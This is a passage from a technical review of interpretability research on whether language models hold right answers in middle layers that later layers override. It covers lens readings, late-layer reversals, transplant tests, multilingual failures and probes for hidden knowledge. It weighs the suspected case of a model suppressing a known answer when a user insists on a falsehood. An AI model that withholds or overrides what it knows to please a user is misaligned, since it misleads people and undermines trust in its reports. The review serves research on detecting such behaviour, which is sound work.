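When no layer qualifies, TTD takes the value L. (The paper prints "max" instead of "min", evidently a slip, because the formula would then always give L.)

The table uses invented margins at four layers of a 32-layer model to show what the two measures detect. Its last row is the Canberra example from earlier.

| Pattern | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 | CoM | TTD |
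|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right throughout | +0.5 | +1.0 | +2.0 | +2.5 | 0 | 8 |
| Late correction | −0.5 | −2.0 | +0.4 | +1.5 | 2.0 | 24 |
| Wrong throughout | −0.5 | −2.0 | −1.2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 32 |
| Late override | −0.2 | +1.5 | +0.8 | −1.1 | 0 | 32 |

A positive CoM doesn't prove that the answer changed, since the model in the third row was wrong at every layer. More importantly for suppressed knowledge, CoM is zero for the late override, even though the model went from right to wrong. Hu and colleagues designed it to detect recovery from a tempting error, so detecting overrides would require swapping the two answers in the formula, which gives the last row a score of 1.5.

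On the capital-city items, both measures were higher when there was a tempting rival. With a rival present, GPT-2, the smallest of three example models, wrongly favoured the big city at every layer, while Llama-3.1 405B, the largest, favoured the capital at every layer. Only OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized model, switched from the big city in the middle layers to the capital in the later ones. Without a rival, all three favoured the capital throughout. So a model can answer such questions correctly without a late correction. Mid-sized models in general had higher CoM scores even on the items without a rival, so the score partly reflects the model and not just the presence of a rival.

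Both measures also rose for atypical animals (whether a whale is a mammal or a fish). CoM did not rise as expected in two other tasks. One asked whether arguments were logically valid when the conclusion conflicted with common beliefs. The other used sentences like "The carpenter is somebody's grandmother. The carpenter is a", where "man" is the stereotyped answer and "woman" the correct one. This task resembles a garden path more than the others, because the first words can lead to an assumption that a later word contradicts. If late-layer reversals worked like reanalysis, this task should have been a good place to find them. One possible reason for the result is that "grandmother" comes several words before the answer, so the model may have dealt with the conflict at earlier positions.

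### Layer depth and human response times

Hu and colleagues also tested whether the way a model's prediction changes across layers helps predict human behaviour. For the capitals, 56 people typed their answers while the researchers logged each keystroke, and another 41 chose between two cities. For the animals, they used existing recordings of mouse movements, which bend towards the wrong answer when people hesitate. They first predicted accuracy, response times and signs of hesitation from the model's final output, then added one measure of the layers at a time. Many of these measures, including CoM and TTD, improved the predictions, although many others explained almost nothing. Larger models did not always predict human behaviour better, and for the animals they did worse.

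*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) found a similar relation in a vision model with 24 layers.

In that experiment, people took about a second longer to pick the odd one out on trials that the model settled in its latest layers than on those it settled earliest. The correlation between layer and response time was 0.80, but it fell to 0.16 after controlling for the model's confidence.

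The relation is weaker still in ordinary reading. In *The Depth of a Prediction*, Riccio and Maturo (2026) calculated the average depth at which a word's surprisal changes, giving larger changes more weight, and compared it with reading times for about 82,000 words of English. People read words that the models resolved late a little more slowly than equally surprising words that the models resolved early. Adding depth improved predictions of reading time about a third as much as the model's overall uncertainty did, and this improvement varied so much between collections of text that its average was not distinguishable from zero. In one collection, the most common words resolved late included "and", "in", "a" and "the", which there is no reason to suppress.

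Riccio and Maturo also describe the study that comes closest to linking the two kinds of time. Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's prediction of a word changes between its first and last layers, and found that this change helps surprisal explain how slowly people read garden-path sentences. So the words that make people revise their interpretation may also need more revision across a model's layers. But this correlation could arise simply because the same words are hard for both people and models, and it doesn't show that they handle the difficulty in the same way.

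### Where the comparison breaks down

The word "ran" gives the reader new evidence that rules out the first reading. A model gets no new words between layers, since the whole question about Illinois is in the prompt before the first layer runs. The comparison still partly holds, because attention moves information between positions at every layer, so a fact stored at "Illinois" may reach the last position only in the middle layers. But that information comes from the model's own computation, and it may only add support for one answer without ruling out the other.

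Each layer also runs only once per position. A reader can go back and reread an ambiguous phrase, but layer 30 can't send its result back to layer 12. Attention gives a model access to earlier words, but their stored states don't change. The closest a model comes to rereading is writing more text, because each new word goes through all the layers. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, wrote slightly longer reasoning on average about garden-path sentences than about reordered versions with no garden path. Some of a model's reanalysis may therefore happen in its written reasoning, where a layer-by-layer reading of the final answer would miss it.

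The direction of the change matters most for suppressed knowledge. In garden-path reanalysis, a reader late in the sentence replaces a wrong interpretation with the right one, as OLMo-2 does when it moves from Chicago to Springfield. Suppressed knowledge would show up as a correct early prediction that later layers replace with a wrong one. The garden-path experiments don't explain why a reader would start with the right interpretation and end with the wrong one.

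Finally, reanalysis is revision, not withholding. Checking whether the earlier answer still affects what the model does later is too weak a test to tell the two apart, because Ding's residue shows that a discarded reading keeps influencing later text even when the model has hidden nothing.

No published study appears to have applied the garden-path analogy to suppressed knowledge or tested it directly. A test would need a model whose late layers correct wrong predictions on plain questions and override right ones when, for example, a user insists on the wrong city. Patching and ablation could then show whether the same attention heads and MLPs produce both kinds of reversal. If different components did, the two would have little in common beyond a change in which answer scores higher.

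## Reversals that hide nothing

Models often change their leading answer between the middle layers and the output even when they have no reason to withhold anything. Most of the changes researchers have measured in these conditions go from a wrong answer to a right one, but some go from right to wrong. Any detector of suppressed knowledge would have to distinguish both kinds of change from actual suppression.

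### First guesses and multiple-choice letters

Gupta and colleagues gave four open models passages from Wikipedia, cut off at random points, and used the tuned lens to read the top prediction for the next word at every layer. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most common tokens was the top prediction more than 75 per cent of the time, although these tokens make up about a third of the model's final predictions. Across the models, later layers replaced 60 to 80 per cent of the early top predictions. When a rare word was the top prediction at the first layer, it was almost never the final prediction.

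Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the limited information in the early layers. Attention has brought in little from the earlier words, and the model's stored facts are mostly in later layers, so a common word is the best guess. But the lens could also produce this pattern. It is trained to match the final probabilities, so at a layer where it could decode nothing useful, it would do best by giving every word its average probability, which puts common words on top. To test for such a bias, Gupta and colleagues trained a new lens in which the word "the" counted for a thousandth of its usual weight. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers, which suggests that the pattern isn't only a product of the lens's training. The plain logit lens mostly shows rare words in the same layers, probably because it can't decode them and most of the vocabulary is rare.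 A single word decoded from the first few layers is therefore not very reliable.

Many of these changes happen before the middle layers, too early to count as late-layer reversals, so multiple-choice questions are more relevant. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions with options A to D, Pythia moved the four letters to the top ranks within the first half of its layers. The leading letter then kept switching, and the middle layers favored A. When Pythia labeled a text's sentiment as positive or negative, "positive" led on average until the last layer, so a correct "negative" probably often follows a late switch. These results are averages over many questions, so they don't show how many individual answers changed. Still, if the right answer is A and the model outputs C, a lead for A halfway through may only reflect the general preference for A.

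Even on plain factual questions, some other word is the top prediction for many layers. When the models recalled a fact correctly, one-token answers emerged on average around layer 15 of 32 in Pythia and layer 20 of 32 in Llama 3 8B. The first token of a longer answer emerged at about layer 25 in both.

### Late corrections on plain questions

Deng measured late corrections more directly, in 17 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. The main test set has 278 pairs of prompts that differ in one decisive element. (In 200 pairs the element flips a value, in 48 it is an explicit negation and in 30 it concerns permission.)

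An invented pair shows how the measure works. One prompt says that visitors may take photographs and the other that they may not, and both then ask whether photographs are allowed. Let m_l(a) be the score of "yes" minus the score of "no" at layer l after the first prompt, and m_l(b) the same after the second. Deng subtracts one from the other, a method known as difference-in-differences:

D_l = m_l(a) − m_l(b)

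| | Layer 16 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" minus "no" after "may" | +1.2 | +3.0 |
| "Yes" minus "no" after "may not" | +1.6 | −2.0 |
| D | −0.4 | +5.0 |

At layer 16 the model favours "yes" after both prompts, and the subtraction removes that shared preference. The result is −0.4, so the model leans towards "yes" more strongly after "may not" than after "may", which is the wrong way round. By the output the difference is +5.0. Deng calls the mid-layer leaning a "wrong-dip" and measures its size at the deepest point in the middle layers. If layer 16 is that point, the dip in this example is 0.4.

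"Wrong" here means opposite to the model's own final answer. The models got at least 97 per cent of the pairs right, so in this experiment "wrong" nearly always means false as well. But on questions that a model answers incorrectly, the same formula would count a lean towards the truth in the middle layers as a dip. The size of a dip therefore can't show whether the later layers corrected an error or overrode a correct prediction.

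To check that the lens wasn't creating the dips, Deng used a form of activation patching called a transplant test, which inserts the vector from a middle layer into an unrelated, neutral prompt and lets the model's remaining layers turn it into an answer. Deng did this for all 278 pairs in 12 Qwen2.5 models (a family of open models from Alibaba). The transplanted vectors pushed the output towards the wrong answer, so the leaning was in the vectors themselves. However, the transplant also cuts the later layers off from the original prompt, which they could normally access through attention. The result therefore shows where the vector would lead without that access, but not that the model was ever about to answer wrongly.

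Another experiment tested whether the last layers do the correcting. Deng multiplied everything that the last 15 per cent of layers add to the residual stream by a factor α:

h_(l+1) = h_l + α · F_l(h_l)

At α = 1 the model runs normally, and at α = 0 these layers add nothing. If they correct earlier errors, weakening them should change the answers with large dips more often than those with small ones. Deng divided the pairs into thirds by the size of the dip in the undamaged model and counted how many answers flipped:

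| Model and test | Flipped, largest dips | Flipped, smallest dips |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, negation pairs | 11.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, role pairs | 29.3% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0% |

The role pairs are a separate set of 200 that test who did what to whom. They also produced larger dips than negation in the transplant test, 0.47 against 0.16 in Qwen2.5-7B.

This is good evidence that some right answers depend on a late correction, and that the dip helps identify them. The pattern was also specific to this kind of damage, since the dips didn't predict which answers would fail when Deng instead stored the weights at lower precision, which does harm throughout the model. But even among the role pairs with the largest dips, the weakening left about 70 per cent of the answers unchanged. Switching off the last layers reduced accuracy on the negation pairs only from 98 to 95 per cent.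 In most cases the correction must already have been complete or unnecessary.

### How much the lens adds

The plain logit lens put Llama-3-8B's average dip at 0.72. The transplant test put it at 0.023, about a thirtieth as much. The two methods might simply use different scales, since they read the vector in different ways. But Deng also reports both measurements for two models on the same 142 held-out pairs:

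| Model | Dip by logit lens | Dip by transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.487 | 0.129 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.716 | 0.049 |

Llama's dip is the larger of the two when measured with the logit lens but the smaller when measured with the transplant. A difference in scale alone couldn't change the order, so an apparently large reversal in Llama can be mostly readout error. Deng warns against comparing model families with the logit lens.

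A tuned lens can err in the opposite direction, as Deng's did when training on the test material made it shrink the dips. Suppose, as an extreme case, that at layer 16 the part of the vector that separates the two answers is always −0.4 when the final difference is +5.0, and +0.4 when it is −5.0. A lens trained on such examples can fit the output perfectly by multiplying that part by −12.5, which turns a leaning towards the wrong answer into an apparent leaning towards the right one. In general text, a small leaning at layer 16 doesn't reliably predict a final leaning the other way, so training on general text doesn't push the lens to flip it.

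### Training can move the dip either way

If late reversals came from training a model to give acceptable answers, they should grow after instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Deng used the transplant test to compare nine base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The t value in the table is the average change divided by its uncertainty, and values beyond about ±2 seldom arise by chance in a single comparison.

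| Model | Change in dip after instruction tuning | t |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.007 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.013 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.140 | 9.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.138 | 7.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.169 | 5.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.182 | 9.37 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.058 | 3.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.028 | −2.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.031 | −1.29 |

Instruction tuning clearly enlarged the dip in the larger Qwen2.5 models, and by a lot. The evidence that it reduced the dip in Llama is much weaker. With nine comparisons, there is nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one would reach a t as large as Llama's without any real effect. It's safer to say that tuning did little in Llama, which had almost no dip to begin with. The next generation of Qwen didn't show the increase either, so it isn't a general effect of instruction tuning.

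Deng also used training to produce two equally accurate versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, only one of which had large reversals. Further training on right answers alone brought the model to 100 per cent accuracy on the held-out pairs and nearly tripled its dip in the transplant test, from 0.129 to 0.360. Adding a penalty for leaning towards the wrong answer in the middle layers gave the same accuracy with a dip of 0.043.

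Deng also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B to reverse their preferred answers, and both learned to do so perfectly. In Qwen, the old preference seemed to persist in the middle layers, and the new one settled only at about 64 per cent of the model's depth. In Llama, the new preference settled at 41 per cent, slightly earlier than the original had. If these readings are right, a model can learn to give the opposite answer with or without a late reversal, so a model that shows no reversal may still have had its original preference overwritten.

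### A last layer that lowers confidence

In the cases so far, later layers mostly improve the answer, but Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found that the last layer makes the right answer less likely. They used 225 prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", mainly with the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers. The logit lens showed "France" ahead of "Paris" at the tenth layer and "Paris" ahead at the eleventh. This switch is harmless in itself, because the model has to pick out the country before it can look up the capital. The probabilities of both words then dropped in the last layer.

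Lv and colleagues traced the drop to two sources. Most attention heads in the last layer attend to the first position of the prompt and copy very common words from there. The MLP then pushes the vector towards an average of all words, weighted by how often they occur. When Lv and colleagues blocked the first effect and subtracted the second, the average probability of the right capital rose from 5.53 to 25.93 per cent. They suggest that the model learned to make less confident predictions because training penalises confident mistakes heavily. They saw the drop in larger models too, including Llama 2 7B, but could test their explanation of the MLP's role only in GPT-2 because they lacked word counts for the other models' training text.

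Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-2 tends to continue with a safe word such as "not". Whether this hedging looks like a late override depends on which wrong answer is used to compute the margin. In the last layer, the margin of "Paris" over "not" could turn negative while its margin over "Lyon" hardly changes. The first margin would suggest that the model had dropped the right answer, when it had only become less likely to predict a city's name.

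The same experiments show that the logit lens can miss a component's effect. The MLP in the eleventh layer contributes much of the change from "France" to "Paris". When Lv and colleagues applied the lens to that MLP's output alone, both words had a probability of about zero. The MLP's effect appeared only when they added its output to the rest of the residual stream.

### Wrong answers supplied by the experimenter

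Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, reports what looks like a much stronger case of suppression. Marín gave four models 300 questions with the answer already attached, once the right one and once a wrong one. For example, a question about which number to dial for an ambulance in the US ended in either "911" or "999". At each layer, the logit lens gave the share of probability that the right answer had of the two:

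κ_l = p_l(right) / (p_l(right) + p_l(wrong)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m_l))

A share of 0.5 means that the answers are equally likely, so the share is another way to express the margin. After a wrong answer, the share fell to 0.08 in the late layers of Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, which corresponds to a margin of about −2.4. Marín concludes that these models retrieve the right answer and then actively suppress it.

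The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The reading comes from the position of the answer, where the model is already predicting the word after "999" and is no longer choosing between the two numbers. After a right answer, the share rose to between 0.77 and 0.90, so in both conditions the lens favoured whichever answer the model had just read. A tendency to stay with the last token would produce this even in a model with no knowledge of American emergency numbers. Marín could have tested this with the questions that had no factual answer, but pooled all question types when reporting the fall after wrong answers. Marín acknowledges that the method can't show how a model chooses between answers.

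The smallest model, Qwen2 1.5B, stayed at 0.50 throughout. Marín takes this as a sign that suppression appears only above a certain size. But the measurement may have failed, since the linear probe had only one valid layer in that model.

### From English to the language of the answer

A reversal can also reflect a change of language. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) gave Llama 2 four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word to translate, such as "fleur". In the first half of the layers, the logit lens showed neither "flower" nor the Chinese word for it. The probability of "flower" then rose sharply, although the prompt contained no English, and the Chinese word overtook it in the last few layers. The same pattern appeared in the models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and when the answer had to be in German, French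 or Russian.

If the Chinese word counts as correct and "flower" as wrong, this is a late correction by definition, even though the meaning was right as soon as either word appeared. English makes up about 90 per cent of Llama 2's training text. Wendler and colleagues propose that the model's middle layers work with concepts whose vectors happen to lie closer to English words than to others, rather than literally translating into English and back. In the simplest task, repeating a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English one.

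The apparent strength of the detour through English depends on the method. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because they expected it to "optimize away" the English stage. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, later applied three methods to the same internal states. The logit lens gave English much more weight than did the tuned lens or a method that compares each state with vectors typical of each language. Nobody knows the true internal language, if there is one, so we can't tell from this disagreement which method is right. English also competed less strongly with other languages in models with more multilingual training. *LinguaMap* (2026) likewise finds an English bias in the middle layers of a Qwen model but none in Bloom, which has more balanced training data.

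There is causal evidence that late layers help set the output language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) switched off late-layer features for one language and added those for another, which moved the word in the second language well up the output ranking.

Sometimes the switch goes wrong, and a right answer in English becomes a wrong one in another language. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, asked Llama 2 7B in Chinese for the capital of Canada. "Ottawa" led in the later middle layers, but the model output the Chinese name for Toronto. They found similar cases in a set of 2,619 facts, where the models answered correctly in English but not in another language. The wrong answer typically overtook the right one only in the final layers, as the model moved into the language of the question.

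Wang, Adel and colleagues then replaced the last layers with a simple linear map, fitted for each language on questions that the model had answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.47 to 76.08 per cent in Llama 2 and from 43.24 to 51.67 per cent in a small Bloom model. So the last layers did lose some right answers that could still be recovered from an intermediate layer. Reading the top word from that same layer with the logit lens and translating it gave the right answer only 13.93 per cent of the time in Llama 2. This may be partly because single tokens were judged against full answers, but it also shows that a few striking examples can be misleading.

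*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often such failures occur in a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. The model was tested on 2,862 facts in six languages and answered only 21.3 per cent of the prompts correctly. In 21.7 per cent of the errors, the right answer appeared in English around layer 21 but never ranked first in the language of the question. These errors make up about 17 per cent of all prompts, nearly as many as the model answered correctly. *PolyFact* (2026) reports a similar failure in Spanish, where "London" ranked high in the late layers but the model didn't produce "Londres". After further training with a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO, the Spanish form ranked above the English one.

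These failures come closer to suppressed knowledge than anything else in this section. A model that answers "Ottawa" in English and "Toronto" in Chinese can give the right answer but doesn't give it in Chinese. However, no user had stated an opinion, and no prompt asked for a falsehood. Lu and colleagues found that the model could translate 56.1 per cent of the answers when directly asked to. They then took the average difference between its internal states on translation prompts and on factual questions, and added it to the residual stream at layer 21 during the factual questions. Among answers that had been right in English at that stage, the share that ended up right in the other language rose from 39.56 to 67.74 per cent. The model had the answer and much of the ability to translate it, but a factual question in another language didn't fully engage that ability.

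## When an early preference counts as knowledge

A model that answers "Ottawa" in English and "Toronto" in Chinese has at least shown that it can give the right answer. Often there is only a lens reading, for example with "Canberra" ahead of "Sydney" at layer 16 of a model that then outputs "Sydney". The conclusion that the model knew the capital and suppressed it rests on four premises:

1. Later layers use what the lens reads at layer 16.
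2. The lead for "Canberra" comes from the content of the question and not from a general bias towards a letter or word.
3. The model reliably answers "Canberra" under neutral conditions.
4. Later layers displaced the answer and didn't simply revise it on evidence.

Any one of these can be false while the other three are true.

### Moving a state to another answer

A lens reading alone can't show that later layers use the word it decodes. To find out, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes.

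Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, did this with 2,256 facts from the public database Wikidata and four instruction-tuned models. The facts have only 62 different answers (24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports), so many questions share each answer. "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?" has the same answer as questions about Argentine towns and films. At every layer, Rana averaged the residual stream at the last position over all the questions that a model answered with "Argentina", and did the same for the other answers. The average is the answer's centroid:

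c_a = (1/|Q_a|) · Σ h_q

Here Q_a is the set of questions the model answered with a, rightly or wrongly, and h_q is the state for question q. Rana built the centroids from questions about half of the people, towns and other subjects, then measured the share of questions about the other half whose state was nearest the centroid of the answer the model went on to give. In every model, this share jumped within a single layer.

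| Model | Layer of the jump | Depth | Share before and at the jump | Errors corrected by a late move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 32 | 47% | 32% → 71% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 of 28 | 71% | 28% → 67% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 of 42 | 62% | 35% → 83% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 16 | 62% | 35% → 74% | 83% |

The last column comes from the causal test. For between 121 and 233 wrongly answered questions per model, Rana shifted the state at one layer by the difference between the two answers' centroids:

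h′ = h + (c_right − c_given)

Before the jump, the shift corrected 0 to 1 per cent of the errors. At 90 per cent of the model's depth, it corrected 83 to 97 per cent, while random shifts of the same size corrected 2 to 4 per cent. Shifting a state towards a randomly chosen third answer produced that answer in 82 to 95 per cent of cases, so the method can produce false answers as well as true ones.

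The late moves were also much larger, at 42 to 49 per cent of the state's length, and may have inserted the answer just before the output. Rana therefore compared moves of equal size in Llama-3.2-1B. A move of 17 per cent of the state's length corrected 36 per cent of errors at the layer of the jump, but at most 2 per cent at the three earlier layers tested. Even a move of 44 per cent corrected at most 4 per cent at those earlier layers. This is good evidence that the model starts to use this part of its state at about the jump. Before then, the answer is partly readable, but changing it has almost no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, a lead at layer 14 of 28 would come well before the jump and be a poor basis for any claim about knowledge.

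Because the centroids follow the answers a model gives, the jump shows when its answer appears, whether right or wrong. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested questions that a model had answered wrongly although the right answer was readable in the middle layers. They removed the right answer's direction from the state at the layer where that answer was clearest. This lowered the right answer's final margin against the model's answer by 1.4 to 3.5, compared with less than 0.1 when they removed a random direction. So later layers can carry a right answer forward even when the model gives a wrong one. Ruscio and Thompson caution that they still need to recheck how they selected the questions and layers.

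### Option A on every question

A hypothetical model shows how badly the second premise can fail. The model answers 400 four-option questions, and A, B, C and D are correct equally often. At layer 16 it favours A on every question, so it favours the right answer on 100 of them.

Suppose a model's middle layers favour A on all of 400 four-option questions, whatever the question, and A is correct on 100 of them. If the model's final answers are right 70 per cent of the time, with the errors spread evenly over the letters, it gets 30 of those 100 questions wrong. Each of the 30 looks like later layers overriding a correct answer. They make up a quarter of the model's 120 errors, so a careless study could report that the model "knew" the answer to a quarter of the questions it got wrong. The example is plausible because Gupta and colleagues found a preference for A in the middle layers of a real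 model.

Changing the order of the options exposes a bias toward a particular letter. If the right answer moves from A to C and A still leads at layer 16, the lead reflects the letter, not the question.

However, a model that always favours A may still have some information about the right answer. Suppose that A leads by 2.0 on average when it is right and by 1.2 when it is wrong. The size of the lead then helps to show whether A is right, even though A always leads. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a real case of this at the output of Qwen3-0.6B. They asked this small model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time. For a randomly chosen pair of one valid and one invalid conclusion, the lead of "yes" over "no" was larger for the valid one 89 per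 cent of the time (an AUC of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance). Requiring a larger lead before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. They chose this threshold using arguments with different logical structures from the ones they tested.

A bias can also be tied to a particular word. A model may associate Barack Obama so strongly with Chicago that it names Chicago as his birthplace, although he was born in Honolulu. The same association would give the right answer to the question of where he taught law. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, looked for such errors in two models' answers to 12,293 prompts. They blocked attention from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the output changed. The models produced errors that depended heavily on the name through much the same internal steps as right answers.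 In Llama, existing detectors distinguished these errors from right answers with an AUC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for other errors. The internal state therefore seems to show more clearly whether a model is recalling something about the subject than whether what it recalls is true.

One can test for this by keeping the name and changing the question. If "Chicago" leads at layer 16 both when the question is where Obama taught and when it is where he was born, the lead shows only an association. Rana did something similar with groups of questions and found that a country's centroid doesn't depend much on the type of question. Centroids built from one type identified the model's answer to other types 76 to 91 per cent of the time. Removing the output directions of all the answer names made almost no difference, so the centroids aren't just those names' rows in the output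 matrix. But Rana acknowledges that they could still represent a plan to say the name.

### Reliable answers and near misses

The third premise needs a standard for "reliably". *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) proposes a strict one. It counts a fact as known only if the model is right more than half the time on each of four questions. For example, two questions ask, in different words, where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two ask which band played its first gig at that club. The paper counts a fact as merely encoded if the model can supply it when given the passage it came from. By these standards, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without written reasoning.

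Many wrong answers are therefore ordinary failures of recall, and one success in a helpful context doesn't show that a later failure was suppression. But requiring the model to answer reverse questions seems unnecessary here. A model that always names Canberra when asked plainly for Australia's capital meets the third premise even if it incorrectly answers "Canberra is the capital of which country?" It matters more that the neutral prompt and the one that produces the wrong answer differ only in the suspected cause, such as a user's opinion.

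Researchers also use multiple choice to test whether a model has an answer it failed to give. Rana calls an error a near miss if the model gets the open question wrong but picks the right option in at least three of four option orders. A model that always picks A would be right in only one order and fail this test. Near misses made up 60 per cent of errors in Llama-3.1-8B, 54 per cent in Qwen, 52 per cent in Gemma and 6 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B. Random picks would pass about 5 per cent of the time, which is close to the figure for Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model.

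Rana then compared three ways to tell near misses from other errors. The first ranks the right answer's centroid by its distance from the state at the layer of the jump. The second ranks the right answer by its probability in the final output, and the third uses the model's confidence in the answer it gave.

| Model | AUC of centroid rank | AUC of output rank | AUC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
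| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The final output is about as informative as the internal state for telling near misses from other errors. The late layers haven't erased that information, so anyone who can see the output probabilities can recover much of it.

Some near misses could still be late overrides. The right answer's centroid had a median rank of 1 or 2 in near misses, depending on the model. A rank of 1 means that the state was closest to the right answer's centroid before the model gave a wrong answer. But at the layer where this rank was measured, the nearest centroid doesn't match the final answer for 17 to 33 per cent of all test questions, so a brief disagreement isn't unusual.

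### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Other researchers argue that models hold knowledge that even their output probabilities don't reveal. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe to judge answers, then used it to choose among 30 answers the model had generated for each question. This improved accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of trivia question, mostly where the model itself showed no preference for the right answer. But on other tasks, the probes rarely did better than the model's own output scores.

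Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out*. For each question, they pair every right answer with every wrong one, and K is the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. A model has hidden knowledge if a score that uses its internal states gives a clearly higher average K than any score based on its output probabilities. They illustrate this by asking Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine.

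| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

K is the share of pairs, each made up of one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer ranks higher. Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. By probability, "Volvo" ranks above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. The probe ranks both above every wrong answer, so its K is 1. Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe's K was on average 40 per cent higher than that of the best output-based score. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. In 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even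 though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

These are cases of hidden knowledge, but not of suppressed knowledge in the sense used here, because the prompts were neutral and the model still couldn't give the answer. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a better prompt may be enough to elicit such facts.

Some of the apparent knowledge may also come from the probe. Villuri and colleagues found that their probe beat the output scores by 0.076 AUC in the smallest model but by only 0.008 in one with 8 billion parameters. When models wrote free answers, ten visible features such as length and completeness predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. Similarly, in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe picked a right answer for 34 of 39 questions, and a rule based on visible features did so for 35. *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi,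 Imezadelajara and colleagues, 2026) argues that probes on a single layer tend to learn word patterns, and reports better results from using the changes between layers.

The gap between a probe's accuracy and the model's also depends on the questions. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained probes to pick the right option and compared them with the model's choices. On most tests of plain knowledge, the probes' accuracy was within one percentage point of the model's. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, the probes were about 20 points more accurate. This could mean that models override their knowledge when a falsehood is popular, but a probe can also learn what right answers look like on a particular test. On BBQ, a test of social bias, about half of the right answers are "undetermined". Llama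 3.1 8B chose that option 13 to 27 per cent of the time, and the probes chose it 38 to 51 per cent of the time. Part of the probes' advantage on BBQ may come from learning that this option is often correct.

### Displaced, revised or too weak

Suppose that on the B58 question the lens showed "Volvo" ahead halfway through the layers and "BMW" at the output. The early lead might come only from the word "Volvo" in the prompt, and a later layer might bring in the fact that BMW makes a B58 engine. The final answer would be wrong, but the reversal would be a failed revision based on relevant evidence that the model misapplied, rather than suppression.

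Telling the two apart requires finding out what the late layers respond to. Ablation can identify the attention heads and MLPs that lower the margin of "Canberra". If these components respond to the user's preference for "Sydney", replacing that opinion with a neutral sentence should remove their effect. They should also lower the margin of "Brasília" when a user insists that Brazil's capital is Rio de Janeiro. If they respond to stored facts about Australia instead, their effect on "Canberra" should stay largely the same after the replacement, and they should have little effect on "Brasília".

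A right answer can also lose because it has too little support. Ruscio and Thompson asked eight models 500 questions each and examined the ones they got wrong. In 23 to 42 per cent of these, the logit lens showed more support in the middle layers for the right answer than for up to eight wrong answers of the same type. They then edited the final state for all the failures. Raising support for the right answer to the level typical of successes put its first token ahead in 83 to 92 per cent of cases, while lowering the leading rival to its typical level did so in only 3 to 8 per cent. This fits a shortage of support better than an unusually strong rival, although an edit can work without reversing the original cause. Raising support also made the whole answer right in only 31 to 38 per cent of cases.

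A clear reading of an answer in the middle layers is a poor guide to how close the model came to saying it. Ruscio and Thompson matched each failure where the answer was readable with one where it was not, choosing pairs in which the answers had lost by similar margins. The readable answers were recovered less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points, though in three models the difference could be chance. If the model had nearly said the readable answers, they should have been the easiest to recover.

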